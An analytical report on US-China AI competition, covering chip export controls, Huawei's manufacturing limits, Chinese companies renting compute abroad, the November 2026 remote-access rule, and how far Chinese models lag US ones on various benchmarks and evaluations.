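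IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei obtained more than two million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies, in violation of US rules. It is therefore also misleading to call all of Huawei's chips homegrown. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B one, so the chips in ChinaTalk's count needed about 1.9 million dies, all of which could have come from TSMC. Chinese factories probably made some of them, but Huawei's past sales are a poor guide to what China can manufacture on its own.

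Rented chips make up the largest and most uncertain part of the total. Chinese companies rent from US cloud providers and from smaller firms in Europe and Asia, and they have whole clusters in Southeast Asia. The biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's simulation is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A forecast from earlier in 2026 put the two companies' largest joint cluster at perhaps 250,000 B300 equivalents by the summer. That is 625,000 H100 equivalents, which would rank sixth among the American sites.

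The supply might allow Chinese companies to rent more computing power than ChinaTalk assumes. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* attributes around 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022 to the main US cloud providers. That is almost 16 times ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies rent, although US developers use part of it. The cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the four largest American ones didn't answer when ChinaTalk asked.

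Long-distance communication delays seem unlikely to stop Chinese developers from using these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk thinks they might. The heavy traffic in a training run is between the chips, which are all in the same data center, and a developer in Beijing only has to send the data and instructions. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the article.

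### Why Huawei can't fill the gap

Huawei designs its own AI chips, but SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has been their main manufacturer since the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometres, a generation that TSMC had in mass production by 2018. Later generations fit more transistors into the same area and use less power for the same work. To make such chips efficiently, SMIC would need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and the Dutch government doesn't allow ASML to sell them to China.

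Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and there are fewer of them. Feith, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expects them to be up to 17 times as powerful in 2027. He says the Ascend 950PR, Huawei's newest chip in early 2026, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers stack several memory chips and mount the stack right beside the processor, so that data travels only a tiny distance. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to produce its own, but is unlikely to make large volumes before 2027 or 2028.

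Analysts disagree about which bottleneck is worse. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies) a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Using all of that capacity for Ascend chips would yield tens of millions of dies a year. Phone chips and other products take much of the capacity, but even a fraction of those dies would be more than Huawei seems able to turn into finished AI chips, which suggests that memory is now the tighter limit.

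CFR deliberately made the generous assumption that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The total computing power of Huawei's output would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Feith, who relies on IFP's estimates, gives a lower figure for 2026. He compares 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents from Huawei with 6.89 million from US companies, which is 43 to 111 times as many.

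These production ratios are several times larger than the 8 to 1 ratio by user because Chinese companies get much of their computing power from American chips, through purchase, smuggling or rental. ChinaTalk's count implies that about two thirds of their computing power comes from foreign-designed chips. In 2024 Chinese customers legally received around a million Nvidia chips, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If the foreign supply stopped, the ratio by user would gradually approach the production ratio as the old chips wore out.

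### Electricity and sites in China

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where builders wait years for grid connections, but it doesn't yet have enough chips to make use of that advantage. Chinese chips are less efficient, so each H100 equivalent in China might draw 2 kilowatts, more than twice as much as at Abilene. At that rate, the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside the country would need 3.6 gigawatts, or about 32 terawatt-hours a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* puts the consumption of all Chinese data centers in 2024 at about 140 terawatt-hours, compared with 184 to 231 for American ones.

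Cheap and plentiful power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips that an American company short of power would reject, but it can't make up for the shortage of chip dies and memory. If Chinese factories overcame that shortage, electricity would become an advantage, since China could build several gigawatt-scale sites sooner than US utilities could connect similar ones.

Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in Hebei province north-west of Beijing, is among the largest known AI sites in China. No Chinese site is likely to come close to the biggest American ones in computing power. All the chips in China in April 2026, including smuggled ones and those from before the export controls, together had only about 1.2 times the computing power that Colossus 2 has now, and many companies own them. The largest supercomputer available to a Chinese developer may well be outside China, in Johor.

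### The export rules from 2022 to early 2026

CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* calls the October 2022 export controls a landmark in US-China relations. They applied to both Nvidia and its competitor AMD, but still allowed chips with slower connections, such as the A800 and H800.

The US government closed that gap in October 2023 with a new measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP at 8 bits is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, while an H20's is about 2,400. The rules also considered performance density, a chip's TPP relative to its area, so that companies couldn't get around the limit by splitting a large chip into small ones. Chips just below the strictest limits fell into what Rhodium Group's *All In* describes as a grey zone, where the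 seller had to notify the government and risked a later ban.

In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. It also blacklisted 140 companies and other organisations to make diversion harder. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* notes that some were in Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Another rule soon required chip manufacturers to check more carefully who was ordering from them, after Huawei's shell companies were discovered. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

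In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It allowed them again that summer, but few followed. By October Nvidia was hoping to sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newest generation of chips. IFP calculated that the B30A was 12 times as powerful as the H20 and that large sales could reduce the US advantage in computing power for 2026 from 31:1 to less than 4:1.

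President Trump instead allowed the H200, an older chip about as fast as the H100 but with more and faster memory. From January 2026, exporters could apply for a licence for each sale. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* reports that, to qualify, a chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, but the B30A's TPP is 12 times the H20's, or more than 28,000, which is over the limit.

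The chips went through the United States first so that the US government could collect a 25% import tariff on them. Washington approved ten Chinese customers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, restricted the imports. In November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese computing power.

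On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping H200s and related chips to China under licence and had no current plans to resume. These sales had brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Divided among the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so most of those chips cannot be part of that quarter's sales. Kress gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links it to the departure of Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, and to the new export rule that the government had released the day before. But that rule doesn't forbid licensed sales to China, and Beijing's refusal to let the chips in may be enough to explain the halt.

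### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, US export controls mostly restricted where chips could be sent, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent it abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule treats a subsidiary as headquartered where its ultimate parent is, so ByteDance can't avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

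The rule counts computing power as significant above a combined TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit format, these could do about 2×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, roughly 60% of V3's training compute. A small company can still rent enough for experiments and a modest service, but the rule covers the computing power needed for anything like a leading model. If the Johor cluster has reached its forecast size, it has more than 800 times the threshold.

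*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), written by the law firm Morrison Foerster for affected companies, explains how the rule addresses obvious workarounds. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a large order into many small ones. The licence requirement also applies if a data center takes on Chinese customers only after the chips have arrived.

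Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will consider applications case by case and hasn't said how many it will approve. The recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use are exempt. This could help ByteDance, whose apps depend on them. Inspectors may find it hard to tell from outside whether a chip is being used to recommend videos or to train a language model.

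The rule also requires a licence for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those countries, but the exemption depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive.

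The effects began at once. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks put related loans on hold, and that cloud deals worth $12.58 billion faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train more of their models at home and serve users from abroad. If they lost all their rented capacity, the ratio of US to Chinese computing power, counted by who uses it, would rise from 8 to 1 to roughly 11 to 1, the ratio counted by where the computers are.

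The new rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it still doesn't clearly cover Chinese companies that rent chips in US data centers. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would bring some of this remote access under the export rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

### The dispute over the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the one important input to AI in which the United States has a large lead. IFP points out that China produces more science and engineering doctorates, generates far more electricity and has the same public internet data, and that DeepSeek has matched US companies' efficiency. Supporters therefore see little sense in selling China the one thing it lacks. Anthropic warned that an authoritarian victory in AI could come "on the back of American compute".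 Its warning may be sincere, but the company also benefits directly if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

The argument against selling the H200 in particular is that Chinese developers could use it to build supercomputers as capable as the American ones for 50% more money, which their government might partly pay. This follows from IFP's estimate that Nvidia's newest generation of chips was about 1.5 times as good as the H200's generation for training and no better for many kinds of inference. IFP made this estimate before developers had shown large-scale use of the newest chips' very short number formats, which could increase those chips' advantage over the H200.

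Nvidia argues that American companies should compete for the Chinese market. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country". Nvidia reasons that developers who use its chips also learn its software and write programs for it, which makes it harder for them to switch to Huawei, whereas a ban guarantees Huawei customers and money for research. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, since China brought it $2.4 billion in revenue in a single quarter even with Beijing's restrictions. IFP replies that sales would do little to slow China's efforts to replace American chips. The Chinese government held back the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong when its own companies were short of computing power, which supports IFP's point. That policy also helps Chinese chipmakers by reserving part of the market for them.

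American makers of chipmaking tools also lose business. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that the controls will cripple them, and cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study which found that export controls impose significant costs on the firms whose technology they are meant to protect. Oracle and data center operators in Southeast Asia could also lose business under the remote-access rule. These losses don't show that the controls fail to slow China down.

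Another objection is that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese account of an American group's visits to 14 AI and robotics companies, compares Chinese developers to Toyota, which learned to build better cars with fewer resources and then overtook Detroit. The article puts China's usable computing power at an eighth of the American total, in line with Pilz and Khan, and adds that more than half of it goes to inference. Chinese developers do face pressure to economise, but a developer with both efficient methods and plenty of chips would do better still. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng named the chip ban as his company's main problem.

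It is also unclear how much of the gap the controls explain. Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese companies were short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. At Epoch's cost estimates, Alibaba's three-year budget would pay for little more than one Colossus 2. The controls explain some of this shortage of money, since a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them. Even without the controls, Chinese developers would probably have had less computing power than American ones in 2026, though the gap would have been much smaller than ten to one.

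## What it means to be ahead, and by how much

US developers have about ten times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, but that is only one kind of lead. The best US model may also score higher than the best Chinese model available on the same day. A US model may have reached a given score months before any Chinese model did. And US companies may have stronger models they haven't released.

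A company can be ahead in one of these ways and behind in another. In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot launched a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53) and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58). OpenAI had far more computing power than Moonshot and had released its model first, but for the moment its model scored lower. The argument for a lasting US lead depends mainly on how soon a Chinese developer can match a US model.

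### From a score gap to a lag

A small gap in score can be a long lag if the leader has been improving slowly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released 13 months later scored 127.2. A developer 1.5 points behind OpenAI at that time was more than a year behind. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gained 7.7 points in eight months, so the same gap was a lag of about a month and a half.

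The reverse happened in late 2026. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index by early December. That is a wide gap, but *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the model's lag at only 93 days.

Points are also hard to compare over time because testers change their scales. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that the older Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in July, when the top two US models scored 60 and 59. K3.1 Pro scored lower in October but is almost certainly not a worse model than K3, so Artificial Analysis had presumably moved to harder tests by then.

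Percentages can mislead even more. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best US and the best Chinese model on such a leaderboard at 2.7%. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, that gap is 40 points, and users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. But the ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to all of them would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any preference. Votes also reflect what people like in a short exchange, which may have little to do with whether a model can finish a day's programming.

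### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

No single test is useful for long. GPT-4 would fail nearly every task in a test that separates the models of 2026, and the models of 2026 would get nearly full marks on a test from GPT-4's time. Few tests cover both. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. It borrows from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, the theory gives the chance that a model solves a task as

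chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Epoch applies this to whole benchmarks and also estimates how sharply each one separates weak models from strong ones. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Epoch can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks if other models were tested on both.

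To make the results easier to read, Epoch scales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Scores are given with decimals, but most recent models have a margin of error of two or three points either way. Epoch also re-estimates the scores as new results come in, which can move a model by a point.

To measure the lag, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score on each day and counts back to the last day when the best US score was no higher. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Every model that led the index in those three years came from the United States.

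### Kimi K2 Thinking and o3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and it scored 145.1. Its lag is the time since the release of the first US model that scored at least as high. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 141.6, and the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.0. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, was the first to score high enough, with 146.8, so the lag is 204 days, or about seven months.

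OpenAI had announced o3 and published test results for it on 20 December 2024. The lag is ten and a half months if counted from that day. The April release date is a better measure of when customers could use the model, while the December date better reflects what OpenAI could build, although the model released in April may have differed from the one previewed.

The margins of error affect the lag about as much as the choice of date does. Epoch's range for Kimi K2 Thinking is 142.8 to 147.0. At the bottom of that range, its lag would be seven and a half months, counted from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. At the top, Kimi would have beaten o3, and its lag would be four months, counted from Grok 4 in July.

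Kimi K2 Thinking wasn't the first Chinese model at this level either. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 145.3 in July 2025, a little over three months after o3's release. That gap is slightly shorter than Epoch's minimum of four months, perhaps because Epoch has revised some scores. No Chinese model passed o3 for the rest of the year, so the lag, counted daily, kept rising. A lag measured only on the days when Chinese companies release their best models will therefore be shorter than Epoch's average over all days.

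A single score also hides large differences between skills. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025), which tests models for the US government, found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 93% of the problems in one maths competition, against 82% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On a test of fixing real software bugs, Kimi solved 56%, against 67% for Opus 4. Epoch's index places Kimi two points above Opus 4, but someone who wants a model to write software would have ranked Opus 4 higher.

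### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's new V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It ran the model itself on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) |
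| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Maths | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| Overall rating | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

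CAISI (2026) calculated the overall rating by applying the simple formula above to individual tasks. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above V4 Pro, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro's rating was close to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

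On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. Most of the disagreement with CAISI comes from PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test, none of which DeepSeek had reported. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, including all three in maths. But CAISI weights each domain equally, so the three maths competitions together count for no more than ARC-AGI-2 alone. Someone who cared mainly about maths and science would infer a much shorter lag from the same table.

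CAISI built one of the private tests, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI hasn't published the tasks, so nobody outside can check whether they favour US models. The agency also has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

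CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't choose them by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. And tests meant to catch models trained on published ones have to be private. These are good answers, though a set of tests chosen in advance may still be unrepresentative.

Independent evidence also supports this. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The gap may be larger on private benchmarks because developers tune their models to the public ones, or because the people who write private benchmarks prefer long, practical tasks, at which open models are weaker. V4 Pro's poor result on the cybersecurity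 test gives some support to the second explanation, because CAISI built that test from challenges on a university's public platform.

The dispute over cost is harder to settle because the answer depends almost entirely on which models are compared. In September 2025 CAISI reported that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its US competitor on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. That competitor was GPT-5.4 mini, a small, inexpensive model. It was the only one left after CAISI excluded US models that were much weaker on public tests or much more expensive per token. The choice is defensible, since a buyer who wants value would look at the cheapest adequate model. The UK's AI Security Institute instead compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which performed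 about as well on its tests. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost 28 cents. All these figures use list prices, so they measure what customers pay and are poor evidence of how much computing power each model uses.

### The tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many people concluded that the US lead was over. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (writing the visible part of websites). K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. Moonshot's own results were less clear-cut. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12.

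A week later the British and American institutes published a joint test limited to cybersecurity, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never got as far as running its own code on the target, which the best US models did in about 20 cases. The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28 or 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest US models.

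K3 was clearly behind in this domain, but the institutes did not say by how many months. They could run only a few tests, and K3's overall cyber rating came from a single benchmark. They also switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers, who use the models with safeguards on, would get less help with an attack.

In *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, the researcher Nathan Lambert judged that K3 had cut the general lag from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The cyber results don't contradict this, because K3 can lag by three months in building websites and by much longer in hacking them.

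### Why the estimates disagree

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a convenient example, because several groups tested this one model within a few months.

| Estimate by | Tests | Comparable US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
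| AISI | simulated network attack | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| CAISI | nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The second row comes from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which looks up the first closed model with the same index score. The British results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The model is the same in every row, so the fourfold range can only come from the tests and how each group used them. The lag is shortest on well-known public benchmarks and longest on private tests and long tasks that a model must do on its own. AISI trusts its network result less than its short-task result because it has only a few such networks, and because a model can stall there if it lacks either hacking skill or the ability to keep working through a long task.

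Estimates of the lag are generally longer for cybersecurity than for general capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the spring, Lyptus Research had estimated 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. But some of this lag may be deliberate. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. A cybersecurity test of the released model would therefore understate what Moonshot can build.

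Many estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. By 2025 this made little difference, since nearly all the leading Chinese models were open and the leading US ones closed. But in 2023 and 2024 Meta's open Llama models were usually ahead of the Chinese ones, so open models as a group were closer to the frontier than China was. This helps explain why Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open models were three months behind on average, while China's average lag on the same index was seven months. The two comparisons could give different results again if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. For now the best open model is Chinese by a good margin. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as China's K3.1 Pro.

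### Whether the lag changed as the large sites opened

The next table puts the main estimates in order of date. "General" means a mix of subjects such as maths, science and programming.

| Date | Groups compared | Domain | Estimate by | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Chinese and US | General | Epoch AI | 14 |
| December 2024 | Open and closed | General | yaroslavvb | 9.8 |
| January–September 2025 | Open and closed | Cybersecurity | AISI | 6–10 |
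| October 2025 | Open and closed | General | Epoch AI | 3 |
| April 2026 | Chinese and US | Five domains | CAISI | 8 |
| May 2026 | Open and closed | General | Epoch AI | 4 |
| July 2026 | Open and closed | Cybersecurity | AISI | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | Chinese and US | General | Interconnects | 3–5 |
| October 2026 | Open and closed | Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| December 2026 | Open and closed | General | Raschka | 3 |

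The last column shows no clear pattern from row to row because the rows measure different things. The estimates are steadier within one domain. The general lag between open and closed models was long at the end of 2024, fell to about three months during 2025 and has stayed at three or four months since. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports a similar figure from Mozilla for September 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag shrank between 2025 and the summer of 2026. Epoch's October estimate of six to seven months may mean that the lag has grown a little since, or only that Epoch and AISI use different tests. CAISI has one comparable estimate for 2026 and describes eight months as typical of the whole period it has tracked.

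The large US sites opened while these lags were flat or falling. If the sites had quickly made US models much harder to match, at least one of the lags should have grown by late 2026, and none clearly has. The most direct case is GPT-6 Astra, which came from OpenAI's largest training run so far. K3.1 Pro overtook it on the Artificial Analysis index within two months. That index relies on the kind of tests on which Chinese models do best, so Astra may still be ahead in other respects.

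It is too early to conclude that the sites have no effect, because only the models of 2026 could use them at anything near their present size, so the record is less than a year long. The measurements are also too rough to detect a small change. Within the margin of error, Kimi K2 Thinking's lag could have been anywhere from four to seven and a half months, so an increase from three months to four or five could easily go unnoticed. An increase to a year or more, which Anthropic thought possible under tighter controls, would be obvious on any of these measures, and nobody has found one.

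A timeline also can't show what would have happened without the sites. Chinese developers got more chips and better methods over the same two years, so with smaller machines, US companies might have lost their lead altogether. In that case, the sites have kept the lag constant. But if most of the progress on both sides came from methods, the sites may have made little difference to the lag. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how Chinese models got so close, which can't be worked out from the lag alone.

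The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Open models were about seven index points behind in October 2025 and about eight behind between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. If US models start improving twice as fast and the lag stays at three months, Chinese models will be twice as many points behind. Something like this may be happening in cybersecurity. AISI counts Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing. It warned in July that its estimate of four to seven months was not a prediction of how soon open models would reproduce those jumps.

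All these measurements leave out unreleased models. OpenAI released o3 almost four months after announcing it, and Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but competing through open releases gives them a reason to publish quickly. If US companies typically hold their best models for four months and Chinese companies for one, a three-month lag between released models means a six-month lag in what the two sides can build.

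## How Chinese developers come close with less computing power

The leading Chinese developers have about a tenth of the computing power of their US rivals, even counting the chips they rent abroad. Yet on most estimates their models reach the level of US models only three to eight months later. Premise 4 of the argument for a lasting US lead is that they can't stay this close, and whether that is true depends on how they do it. They have designed models that need less computing, and they build on methods that others have already tested. According to US companies and intelligence agencies, they also train on the outputs of American models.

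### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

About 2.664 million of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours went to pre-training, 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts, and only 5,000 to post-training. The famous $5.6 million is the cost of renting the chips for those hours. It covers one successful training run and leaves out earlier research and trial runs, salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. The reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1-Zero would have added about $200,000 at the same rental rate.

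If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips at the time, training V3 would have kept them all busy for only 56 hours. Renting that many for a year at $2 an hour each would have cost $876 million. The $5.6 million is a fair price for the run, but it is a poor guide to what a company must spend to be able to carry one out.

According to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), US agencies claimed in September 2026 that DeepSeek could understate this figure because it had trained on the outputs of American models. Training on such outputs wouldn't change the number of chip-hours, but it would mean that some of the work behind V3 took place on American chips at American companies' expense, which DeepSeek's calculation doesn't include.

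### Running a small part of a large model

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. In a mixture-of-experts layer, much of the work is divided among many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only the highest-scoring ones. The experts are trained together without assigned subjects, and each learns from the tokens it receives. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on Moonshot's technical report, explains that all but one of K3's 93 layers have 896 experts and run 16 of them for each token, plus two shared experts that process every token.

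Training compute depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token, while the total number of parameters determines how much it can store. The table covers only pre-training and uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures for V4-Pro, and Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives those for K2. The row for K3 assumes that Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

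| Model | Released | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 15.5 trillion | 3.0×10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 33 trillion | 9.7×10^24 |
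| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1×10^25 |

If their chips had rented for the same price as V3's and worked at the same rate, pre-training would have cost about $16 million for V4-Pro and $33 million for K3. K3 would then have used about as much compute as GPT-4 did three years earlier, and between 1/70 and 1/30 of the rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That estimate covers Astra's whole training run, including reinforcement learning, so the true gap is probably somewhat smaller.

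A model that ran all of K3's parameters for every token would need 27 times as many operations. It would probably also be better, so the reduction at equal quality is less than 27-fold. The design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because any token may need any expert, so all of them have to be loaded. Even at four bits each, K3's parameters alone take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s. In its Kimi K3 announcement, Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 closely connected chips.

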